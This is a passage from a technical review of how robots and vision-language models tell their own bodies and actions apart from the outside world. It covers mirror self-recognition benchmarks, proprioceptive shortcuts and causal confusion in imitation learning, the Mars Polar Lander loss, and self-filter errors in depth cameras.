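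Still, the models often needed specific questions to make full use of the current picture. In a test of 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, removing the questions in the third step, such as whether the seat would be directly behind the body after a turn, cut the share of targets reached from 27% to 2%. The share also fell, to 13%, when the harness supplied ten pictures instead of one.

Adding raw joint angles to a model's input might not be enough either. In the outline-matching study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did little or no better than guessing, even though they received the joint angles of the G1 humanoid.

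### Choosing the cube that matches one's own colour

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) had eight vision-language models (VLMs) control a simulated robot that could see its own colour only in a mirror. In four of the five conditions, the room contained three coloured cubes, and the robot had to go to the one that matched its body. At each step, the VLM received one picture, a short text record, the robot's position and orientation, and in most conditions a warning if the robot had just bumped into a wall.

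Each VLM completed 21 runs per condition. The table shows how many were successful. Choosing a cube at random would succeed about seven times.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement about colour | Other robots present | Partly hidden reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
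| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

These samples are small. A model that succeeds in 11 of 21 runs could plausibly have a true success rate from about 32% to 72%, so most differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance.

With a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always found the right cube. The mirror was unlabelled, but the instructions told the model to identify its own colour "using mirror evidence", so the test doesn't show whether a model would use a mirror without being told to.

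Without a mirror, the robot could not find out its colour, so this condition serves as a control. Most models did worse than chance, partly because many runs ended without a choice. Claude's 11 successes may be luck, since random choices would do at least that well about 6% of the time and eight models were tested. In their reports, Claude named a colour for itself in all 21 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20, both without evidence. The instructions still mentioned the mirror, which may have encouraged guessing.

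In the **false-statement condition**, the instructions began by telling the VLM that it was a robot of a different colour from its actual one. Claude's score dropped from 19 to 3, although the mirror came into view in every run. GPT 5.1's score stayed at 11. Models usually treat their opening instructions as reliable, so this condition measures which source they trust at least as much as how well they read a reflection.

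**With other robots present**, one to six of them moved around the room and also appeared in the mirror. The VLM was supposed to work out which reflection moved in response to its own commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube in 15 runs, but it could have done so without comparing the reflections' movements with its commands. A robot's reflection appears straight ahead when it faces the mirror squarely, and mistaking another robot of the same colour for itself would still lead it to the right cube. Each VLM also received only one picture at a time, so it had to track movement through its own written notes. The robot Nico, by contrast, compared its motor activity with every frame.

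**With a partly hidden reflection**, there was no cube to choose, and a run succeeded if the VLM's final report gave its own colour correctly. The instructions covered exploring the room and observing the other robots, but not reporting its own colour. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models could not recognise themselves.

#### Saying the right colour and choosing the wrong cube

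The models often described themselves correctly without acting on the description. After the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 20 of 21 runs but chose the right cube in only seven. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that a model's fluent statements about itself are poor evidence of self-identification.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A model gets credit for naming the right colour even once, so one that keeps changing its answer will often get credit. Claude got it in 16 of the 21 runs without a mirror. The robot also had to reach the cube within 100 steps. Among the other robots, Ministral 3 14B made a choice in only eight runs and was right in seven of them, so its low score mostly reflects slow or indecisive movement.

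#### Finding the figure one controls in a game

Video games pose a similar problem when several figures could be the player's. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues had 124 people play simple games in which they first had to work out which figure they controlled. People did this almost as efficiently as possible. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, were far less efficient, although they can master much more complicated games. An algorithm can therefore become good at a game without learning a quick, general way to identify the figure it controls. These algorithms are not VLMs, so the result doesn't predict how a VLM would do.

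### Giving a model the geometry of its body

*Know Your Body*, which separates failures of movement from failures of the task, also tested whether explicit information about the body improves control. Its harness, KnowBody, connected a real Franka arm with a gripper and three cameras to OpenAI's GPT6, a newer model than any in HumanCLAW or MIRROR.

The system starts from a single recording of the arm putting bread into a basket, which was not one of the test tasks. It uses the recording to learn how gripper movements shift the wrist camera's picture. The gripper's shape comes from separate measurements. GPT6 can then query the system for which way to move to shift the picture as desired, where the tip of a held tool is, or whether the arm can follow a proposed path. If the system lacks the measurements for an answer, it returns "unknown".

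The tool tip shows why this matters. The robot accepts commands for the position of its gripper, but a pen writes at its tip:

gripper target = desired tip position − offset from gripper to tip

The pen tip's offset from the gripper turns with the gripper. Suppose the tip is 12 centimetres directly below the gripper and touches the paper. If the gripper tilts by 30 degrees without otherwise moving, the tip swings 6 centimetres sideways and rises 1.6 centimetres off the page. A model that ignored the offset would see no ink and might conclude that the pen was dry, which would be an own-as-outside error.

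GPT6 attempted each of four tasks eight times, four with KnowBody and four with a standard harness. The team also tested a version of π0.5 that had been trained on demonstrations from a similar arm, without training it further for these tasks.

| Task | GPT6 with KnowBody | GPT6 with standard harness | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 19 of 20 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 20 |
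| Write a digit | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 20 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 20 |
| All tasks | 75% | 25% | 26% |

If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap as large as 12 successes against 4 would appear in only about 1% of such comparisons. So KnowBody probably helps, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from body information, because KnowBody also keeps structured records of earlier actions, checks paths before the arm moves and uses a separate review to decide whether a task is finished. A fairer test of body information would keep these features and remove only the answers about the body.

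The duck task shows that a policy can do well without an explicit body model when the task resembles its training. π0.5 failed at writing and pouring, where the position of a held object matters more, though a lack of training on these tasks could also explain the failures.

HumanCLAW and MIRROR tested commercial models that newer ones have since replaced, so those scores may understate what current models can do. GPT6's results with the standard harness suggest that a newer model alone does not solve the problem.

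### When joint readings mislead a policy

Most real robots can easily supply the joint readings that HumanCLAW left out. But a policy trained on demonstrations may rely on them when it should use its cameras. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a robot that had to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere. The researchers made the gripper close too early, so that its posture suggested a successful grasp while the camera showed that it had missed. In 46 of 50 trials, the VLA π0 carried on to the destination without the cup.

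When they replaced the posture readings with zeros, this happened in only 17 of 50 trials, and the robot went back for the cup in the other 33. But its success rate in ordinary trials fell from 70% to 40%. π0 had learned with posture readings, and the zeros were unlike anything in its training, so the drop doesn't prove that a policy needs those readings.

#### Training without posture readings

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) left the proprioceptive readings out during training as well. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, then changed the table's height.

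| Table height | With readings | With readings shifted to match the table | Without readings, one ordinary wrist camera | Without readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm (as in training) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

In training, the pen was always at the same height, so the policy could learn to close the gripper at a certain height instead of when the camera showed the pen. The column with shifted readings shows that this caused the failures, because the policy worked perfectly again when the researchers shifted the height readings by the same amount as the table.

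Across the real-robot tasks, leaving out the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when objects or arms moved sideways. These gains required cameras that showed everything relevant to the task and a policy that commanded movements relative to the hand's current position. When the policy commanded changes in joint angle instead, it failed every test at a new height, because the same change moves the hand differently in different postures. Even the successful policies sometimes needed more training when the background changed.

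#### Why a network prefers the easy signal

*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies with both vision and proprioception did 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone. To find out when the problem arose, the researchers let a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the combined policy for ten time steps. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly hurt performance when the arm had to change its movement and locate the next target.

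Lu and colleagues explain this by how networks learn. When a gripper closes, one number in the posture readings changes sharply, while only a few pixels change in the picture. The network can reduce its training error fastest by using that number, and its visual part then learns less. Their remedy is to slow down learning from posture at the moments when vision matters most:

size of posture update = normal size × (1 − probability that the movement is changing)

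If the software estimates a probability of 0.8, the part of the network that handles posture makes only a fifth of its normal adjustment (leaving aside a constant that sets the overall strength). In the paper's tests, policies trained this way did better than vision-only policies, so the readings helped once they no longer displaced vision.

A robot's starting pose may also serve as a shortcut. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) examines whether a two-armed humanoid uses its starting pose to choose how to act. The paper also cites evidence that policies perform better in unfamiliar conditions when they receive posture relative to the start of the task instead of absolute positions.

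#### Where the readings help

Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared ways of supplying posture readings to π0.5 while keeping everything else as similar as possible. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, π0.5 succeeded 54.6% of the time without the readings and 55.7% to 57.7% with them, depending on where they entered the network. Only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Information about the robot's recent movement helped more than information about its current posture. On 20 longer tasks, feeding the current reading directly into the part of the model that produces movements gave 28.2% success, about the same as using no reading (28.4%). Feeding in the last eight readings gave 39.0%. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about how the robot had been moving. Much longer histories, of up to 96 readings, made precise tasks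 such as turning knobs harder.

These modest gains are consistent with the failures at new table heights. The longer kitchen tasks were the same types as in training, so the learned links between posture and action still held, whereas moving the table broke them. Most of the kitchen comparisons also relied on a single training run in simulation, and the readings included the robot's position in the room as well as its posture.

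Posture can also guide which parts of an image a policy uses. In *Think Proprioceptively*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the robot's posture and the instruction together to select the relevant patches of each image. They report better results on a simulated benchmark with about 12% of the patches.

Joint readings might even have revealed that the robot had missed the cup, because fingers usually close further on nothing than around a cup. A forward model that predicted the gap between its fingers would have produced a residual, which could have prompted the robot to look again.

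## Mistaking one's own actions for evidence about the world

The robot that carried on without its cup treated its own closed fingers as evidence of a successful grasp. In this kind of own-as-outside error, a controller mistakes a result of its own action for evidence about the world. It may learn this error in training, from signals that a demonstrator's actions produced. It may also learn correctly from the demonstrations but make the error in use, by treating its own guesses as if they were the demonstrator's.

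### Braking because the brake light is on

Behavioural cloning trains a network to imitate an expert's recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the method's main weakness with an imagined car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on.

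Suppose a recording has 100 frames, the driver brakes during 20 frames in a row, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. Copying the light gives the right answer in 98 frames and fails only when the driver starts or stops braking. Further recordings would not expose the problem, because the driver controls the light in those too. On the road, the network controls the brake. The light is off at first, so the network never brakes.

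De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopper, and playing three Atari games. They trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations but gave only one the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better but scored lower when it played.

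De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. They call this strong evidence of causal confusion. But the number of collisions varied widely, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the network drive worse.

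Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs are real causes. In the hill task, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. Ranking the inputs by correlation would therefore put the misleading previous action above one of the real causes.

To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network with random sets of inputs hidden, so that it can act on any combination of them. They then run it with different combinations and keep the one that earns the most reward. On the hill and hopper tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. Asking the expert what to do when the combinations disagreed also helped on these two tasks, but not on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that each represent one thing, so for the games they first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers.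 *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human demonstrators looked to guide the network towards the real causes.

### Repeating the last action

A controller can make the same mistake without a brake light if it can work out its previous action from what it sees. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and then sets off. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green. If the network were driving, though, it would repeat its own previous action, which was to wait, and so never set off.

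Wen and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert controlling six simulated bodies, using two successive observations as input. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for a running cheetah and 38 times smaller for a humanoid. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some cheetahs never started to move.

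Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. This fits the copycat explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the cheetahs that never started, because failure can itself make actions predictable. For example, an imitator that has fallen over may keep sending much the same commands.

To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues added an opponent network trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features. They trained the imitator to make that recovery difficult. The opponent also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the imitator to discard information that both actions share. This method improved performance without further access to the expert or the simulator.

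#### Do current robot policies still copy?

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of movements. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that these policies rely too little on past actions, whereas older policies relied on them more than the experts did. The link between successive actions in diffusion policies was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. They therefore trained policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones. When choosing how to act, the robot can generate several plans and pick the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it actually did. Across six simulated and four real tasks, the method roughly tripled the success of policies that used a long history.

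In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) still found that robots with long histories relied on incidental details, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the demonstrations. For example, a robot that misses a spoonful of sugar twice has a history unlike any in its training. In a simulated task that involved entering a seven-digit password, training a policy to track how many buttons it had pressed made its count more accurate on demonstrations but cut its success rate from 56% to 19%. Their method uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and keeps only those. They report 70% higher success than the best alternative on four tasks with real two-armed robots.

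Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they found that with enough data and a suitable network, long observation histories did little harm on most of their tasks and helped on those that required memory. Using its last 92 observations, a real robot learned from 100 demonstrations to scoop marshmallows exactly twice and then press a button. The researchers also point out that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. The evidence that policies copy their own previous actions is therefore good for older policies in simulation but mixed for current robots.

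### When a correction cancels the original action

A different version of the problem arises when a small network learns to correct a large policy. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, let a person take over whenever a robot was about to fail. The small network then learns the difference:

correction = operator's movement − policy's movement

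Suppose the policy would move a plug 10 millimetres to the right and the operator moves it 7, so the correction is −3. If the small network receives the policy's movement as an input, it can subtract the 10, but it then has to work out the operator's whole movement of 7 from the camera images. In effect, it has to learn the task without the large policy, from only a handful of examples. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues withhold the policy's movement and supply only its size.

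When the movement is an input, learning the correction is provably equivalent to learning the whole task. The proof doesn't fully explain the failure, because the same equivalence would hold without that input if a small network could reproduce the large policy from the images. In practice, reproducing a large policy is harder than copying a movement given as input.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received the policy's movement as input lowered success to 40%, while adding one without that input raised it to 95%. On a real robot, two hours of human corrections raised success at inserting plugs from 3 of 30 trials to 16 of 30. Guo and colleagues did not test the first kind of network on the real robot, so the plug result supports their method but doesn't show that causal confusion was the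 obstacle.

They also note that nearly every form of causal confusion has so far needed a separate fix, and that none of these fixes has been shown to work on another form.

### Treating one's own guess as an expert's choice

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that a model can make even when it has learned its demonstrations perfectly. In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model watches many rounds but is never told what the expert knows. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize.

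If the model sees the expert open the left box, it can infer where the prize is:

P(prize left | expert opens left) = (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now gives each box a 50% probability of holding the prize, so it picks "left" at random. If it treats this pick as the expert's choice, the same formula raises the probability that the prize is on the left from 50% to 100%. If it had picked "right", the formula would have raised the probability for the right-hand box to 100% instead. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

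The formula does not apply because the model's guess did not depend on where the prize was. The model would have guessed "left" half the time in either case:

P(prize left | model guesses left) = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

In causal inference, an action chosen in this way is an intervention, written do(left). The action is not evidence about the hidden cause that would have guided an expert, but its result is, since a frog in the left box shows that the prize is in the right one. Under the corrected rule, the agent therefore updates its beliefs on the result of its action but not on the action itself.

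#### Growing more confident after each failure

The error can also grow over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is best by three, because losing is three times as likely on a bad arm. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds, so each loss leaves the model more confident:

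| Probability that arm 3 is best | Own choice treated as the expert's | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After one loss | 33% | 7.7% |
| After two losses | 50% | 2.7% |
| After three losses | 67% | 0.9% |

In one simulated run, the uncorrected model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. With the correction, the model ended up choosing mostly arm 1 in all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the results match the calculation's prediction.

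#### When the error matters, and how to train it away

Self-delusion does little harm if the model can see what the expert saw, such as a label on the box. A household robot may lack that information, because people who fetch tape usually know which drawer it is in, and a recording does not show what they know. A robot trained on such recordings might open the wrong drawer, take its own choice as a sign that the tape is there, and keep searching there. Ortega and colleagues did not test a robot, so this remains a prediction from theory.

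Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the answer states what they would have done. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, whatever the model did. The model learns that its own earlier actions are not evidence about the hidden cause. This requires an expert to be available during training. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from recordings alone, and more recordings of the same kind would not help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training a model on recordings first, so that it learns the structure of the task, and then removing the delusion with a shorter period of training on its own actions.

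Ortega and colleagues compare their correction to an efference copy, since both let a system distinguish its own actions from outside events. A robot already records its commands, so it can easily mark which actions were its own, but its model still has to learn to use that mark correctly.

### Learning what the agent controls

Predicting actions can also help an agent learn which parts of a scene respond to it. An inverse model receives the observations before and after an action and predicts what the action was. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used one to make an exploring agent ignore distractions. A flickering lamp, for example, doesn't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent it.

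Predicting an action from the observations just before and after it is often not enough. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the picture displays the agent's last action, the network can read it off and ignore everything else, much like the network that relied on the brake light. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses observations several steps apart. The network predicts the first action taken between them, and a limit on how much it can store makes it discard irrelevant detail. This method kept track of a robot arm despite changes in lighting and background. Islam, Tomar and colleagues applied a similar method to a simulated scene with nine agents, only one of which responded to the commands.

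(Even several steps can miss something the agent controls. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a counterexample and shows that adding a forward model solves it.)

#### Why random action helps

Lamb and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the agent ignored outside events while collecting its data. Suppose instead that an arm moves left whenever a lamp is green and right whenever it is red, and that the lamp changes at random. After two steps, the arm is often back where it started, so its position doesn't show which way it moved first. In those cases, a network that predicts the first move from the arm's position alone is right half the time, while one that also uses the lamp's colour is always right. Training therefore favours treating the lamp as something the arm controls, which is an outside-as-own error.

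If the arm moves at random, the lamp no longer helps to predict the arm's movements. The proof also holds for any other way of acting that ignores the lamp. Human demonstrations usually don't meet this condition, because people act on what they see. The experiments by Islam and colleagues do not test this problem directly, because the background videos and other agents they added were unrelated to the agent's choices.

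A robot that moves at random rarely picks up a cup, and it can cause accidents. Random movement also doesn't distinguish the robot's body from a person who steps aside when the arm approaches, because the robot does influence that person. In a simple simulated grid, Islam and colleagues found that their method represented both the agent and a block it could push. Like the timing methods, these methods therefore detect agency rather than ownership.

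#### Video without recorded actions

Many developers want robots to learn from ordinary video, which contains no record of motor commands. In a latent action model, one network summarises the change between two frames in a short code, and another uses the code and the first frame to predict the second. If a bird flies past while a hand moves, the code has to describe both movements. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, in a simplified linear model, the codes include changes the agent didn't cause, and that training with some recorded actions makes the codes more consistent across different surroundings. Their experiments with linear and nonlinear models support these results. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) also argues for using some recorded actions, while *Segment to Focus* (2026)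 explores how to train without them.

### How much depends on having a body

The evidence differs from one error to another:

| Error | Theory | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an effect of an action for its cause | Causal analysis by de Haan and colleagues | Five tasks | Related failures with posture readings |
| Repeating the previous action | Explained by correlated actions | Six tasks by Wen and colleagues | Mixed results for policies with long histories |
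| Cancelling the action to be corrected | Proof by Guo and colleagues | 40% success with the flaw, 95% without | Only the corrected version tested |
| Treating one's own guess as an expert's | Derivation by Ortega and colleagues | Three short runs | Not tested by Ortega and colleagues |
| Counting an outside event as controlled | Follows when the assumption behind Lamb and colleagues' guarantee fails | Not tested directly by Islam and colleagues | Not tested directly by Lamb and colleagues |

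None of these errors requires a body. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats causal confusion and self-delusion as cases of a general problem, in which a hidden cause affects both the expert's actions and what the imitator observes. Causal confusion can also occur without involving the agent's own actions. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot that should have looked only at a cube also relied on the surroundings, and its performance dropped sharply when they changed slightly.

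A body makes the problem harder to avoid because its state depends partly on the agent's past commands. A limb's speed partly reflects the last command, and its position reflects many earlier ones. A robot often needs both signals for control, so its designers can't always remove them.

The robot that put a pen in a holder, for example, relied too much on the height of its hand. Zhao and colleagues also tried the milder remedy of adding random errors of up to 5 centimetres to the height reading during training, rather than removing the posture readings. The robot then succeeded in 24 of 30 trials on the lower table and 11 of 30 on the higher one, and still succeeded every time at the original height.

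## Accidents and self-damage that such errors can cause

Errors similar to those that make a robot fail to put a pen in a holder can also break a robot or hurt someone. The evidence for such harm falls into four grades. Harm is established if repeated observation shows both the harm and its cause. It is probable if an investigator or operator has named a likely cause that no recording confirms. The third grade covers errors that have appeared only in laboratory experiments. The fourth covers errors that are merely possible, meaning that they are inferred from how the software works, without a documented accident.

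| Case | Type of error | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maps its own arm as an obstacle | Own-as-outside | Failed or roundabout movements | Established |
| Loss of Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Own-as-outside | Destroyed spacecraft | Probable |
| Humanoid thrashing with its feet off the ground, 2025 | Own-as-outside | Damaged robot and equipment | Probable |
| Robot misjudges where its hand is after seeing a fake or rotated hand | Outside-as-own | Wrong reaching | Laboratory |
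| Sound or vibration produces false motion readings | Outside-as-own | Wrong corrections | Laboratory |
| Software deletes a person's hand along with the robot's body | Outside-as-own | Collision with a person | Possible |
| Robot hits itself or forces a jammed joint | Either | Damaged robot | Possible |

None of these cases is an established injury to a person. (Collisions were common among the simulated bodies that VLMs steered through houses, and the video-game car with a form of brake-light confusion crashed more often, but nothing physical broke.)

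### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to touch down near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. The board had no data from the descent, so it worked from designs, tests and software. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the engines probably shut down too early.

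Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that registered contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from one leg was enough to stop them. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could briefly trigger the sensors. According to JPL, the software would then have gone through four steps:

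1. It reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two touchdown readings in a row, it sets a flag for that leg to "touched down".
2. The jolt ends and the sensor correctly reads "no touchdown" again. The flag stays set, because the program lacks a line to reset it.
3. About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the software checks whether any sensor is stuck on. None is, so all three pass as healthy.
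4. The software now finds a set flag and a healthy sensor, and turns off the engines.

At that height the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Without thrust, Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared would have accelerated it further:

impact speed = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the lander would have hit the ground with about 84 times the intended energy.

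#### How likely the false signal was

In tests, the jolt triggered the sensors for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. In between, the outcome depends on when the signal starts:

chance of two readings = (duration in milliseconds − 10) ÷ 10

A 16-millisecond signal from a leg sensor has a 60% chance of shutting down the lander's engines. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for 2001, twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The legs produced signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second, so each test included one signal that was certain to shut down the engines.

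The board called this evidence compelling but could not rule out other causes. It rated six other failures as plausible, including a damaged heatshield, loss of control and a landing site too rough to survive. (It also considered whether the radar might have taken the lander's own discarded heatshield for the ground. That would be another own-as-outside error, but the board found no support for it.)

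#### Why nobody caught it

The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but this rule was missing from the document the programmers worked from. The system requirements also did not mention false signals. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from a review of the code.

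In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. Technicians fixed the wiring and checked the sensors by pushing up on the feet, but did not unfold the legs again. An engineer testing the 2001 lander later revealed the fault by pressing the button for simulating touchdown too early. Although the engineer let go of the button, the engines still shut down too soon.

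The lander could have avoided this error without a forward model. Its own computer had ordered the legs to unfold, so the software could have ignored the sensors for the next few seconds. This would have worked because a lander 1,500 metres up can't be touching the ground. The corrected software for the 2001 lander resets the flag. Switching off a response during movement is not always enough, however. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt showed that a fly does not simply switch off its reflex while it turns, and a robot arm that ignored contact whenever it moved would miss the collisions it most needs to detect.

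### Robots that treat their own arms as obstacles

Many robots use depth cameras to plan paths around obstacles. The camera often sees the robot's arm too, and a planner that found the arm in its map would conclude that the robot had already hit something. Most systems therefore remove the robot's body from the image with a self-filter, which typically works in four steps:

1. The software uses the joint angles and a model of the robot's shape to calculate where the body should be.
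2. It converts each pixel of the depth image into a point in space, using the camera's calibrated position.
3. It deletes every point on the body or within a set margin around it.
4. It builds the map of obstacles from the remaining points.

The second step goes wrong if the camera has moved since calibration. If a knock turns the camera by 1 degree, an arm 1.5 metres away appears to shift by 1.5 × tan 1° = 0.026 metres. *Multi 3D Camera Mapping for Predictive and Reflexive Robot Manipulator Trajectory Estimation* (2016) describes a filter with a margin of 5 millimetres. At 1.5 metres, a turn of 0.2 degrees would use up that margin, and parts of the arm would start to appear in the map.

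Timing errors have the same effect. An older version of NVIDIA's self-filter treated depth images and joint readings as simultaneous if they were up to 0.1 seconds apart. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres, a distance equal to the filter's default margin.

In practice, filters sometimes fail to remove all of the robot's own body from its sensor data. *FlowBotHD* (2024), on a robot that opens doors, reports that points trailing from the robot occasionally remained because its filter assumed perfect calibration. NVIDIA's developer guide for *Isaac for Manipulation* warns that a shiny robot can cause camera errors, and that the resulting false obstacles may make planning fail. Tuebel (2021) wrote on a robotics forum that a badly chosen camera range can leave obstacles in the middle of the robot. Sensors mounted on the arm have the same problem because in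 some postures they point at the robot's other links (*Generating Whole-Body Avoidance Motion through Localized Proximity Sensing*, 2024).

This is the best-established error in the table and usually the least harmful, because the robot tends to stop or take a detour. It could do more harm if the robot reacts to obstacles by reflex. The robot in the 2016 paper first retraces its path when something approaches, and if that doesn't help, it moves directly away. If it mistakes its own elbow for an obstacle, neither response can get it away from the elbow, and a sudden movement could drive the arm into a real obstacle.

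### When the filter deletes a person's hand

A wider margin prevents many of these false obstacles. For a robot that the filter does not fully remove, NVIDIA's *isaac_ros_cumotion_robot_segmenter* suggests increasing the margin from its default of 5 centimetres. But the filter cannot tell whether a point inside the margin belongs to the robot. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026), on remotely controlled arms, gives a typical rule:

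keep a point only if its distance from part j > radius for part j, for every part of the robot

A person's hand that comes close enough fails this test and disappears, which is an outside-as-own error.

#### How close is too close

Suppose a hand is 3 centimetres thick and 8.5 centimetres wide. If it is between the arm and the camera, the camera sees only the side facing away from the arm, which is 3 centimetres farther from the arm than the gap between them. The hand disappears completely when:

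gap + 3 centimetres ≤ margin

If the hand is instead beside the arm, with its edge touching the arm, the camera sees the hand's full width, but the filter removes the part inside the margin. The table compares these losses with the camera movement each margin allows for.

| Margin | Camera turn it absorbs at 1.5 metres | Gap at which a hand in front of the arm disappears | Width left of a hand touching the arm's side |
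|---|---|---|---|
| 5 millimetres | 0.2° | Never | 8 centimetres |
| 5 centimetres | 1.9° | 2 centimetres or less | 3.5 centimetres |
| 10 centimetres | 3.8° | 7 centimetres or less | None |

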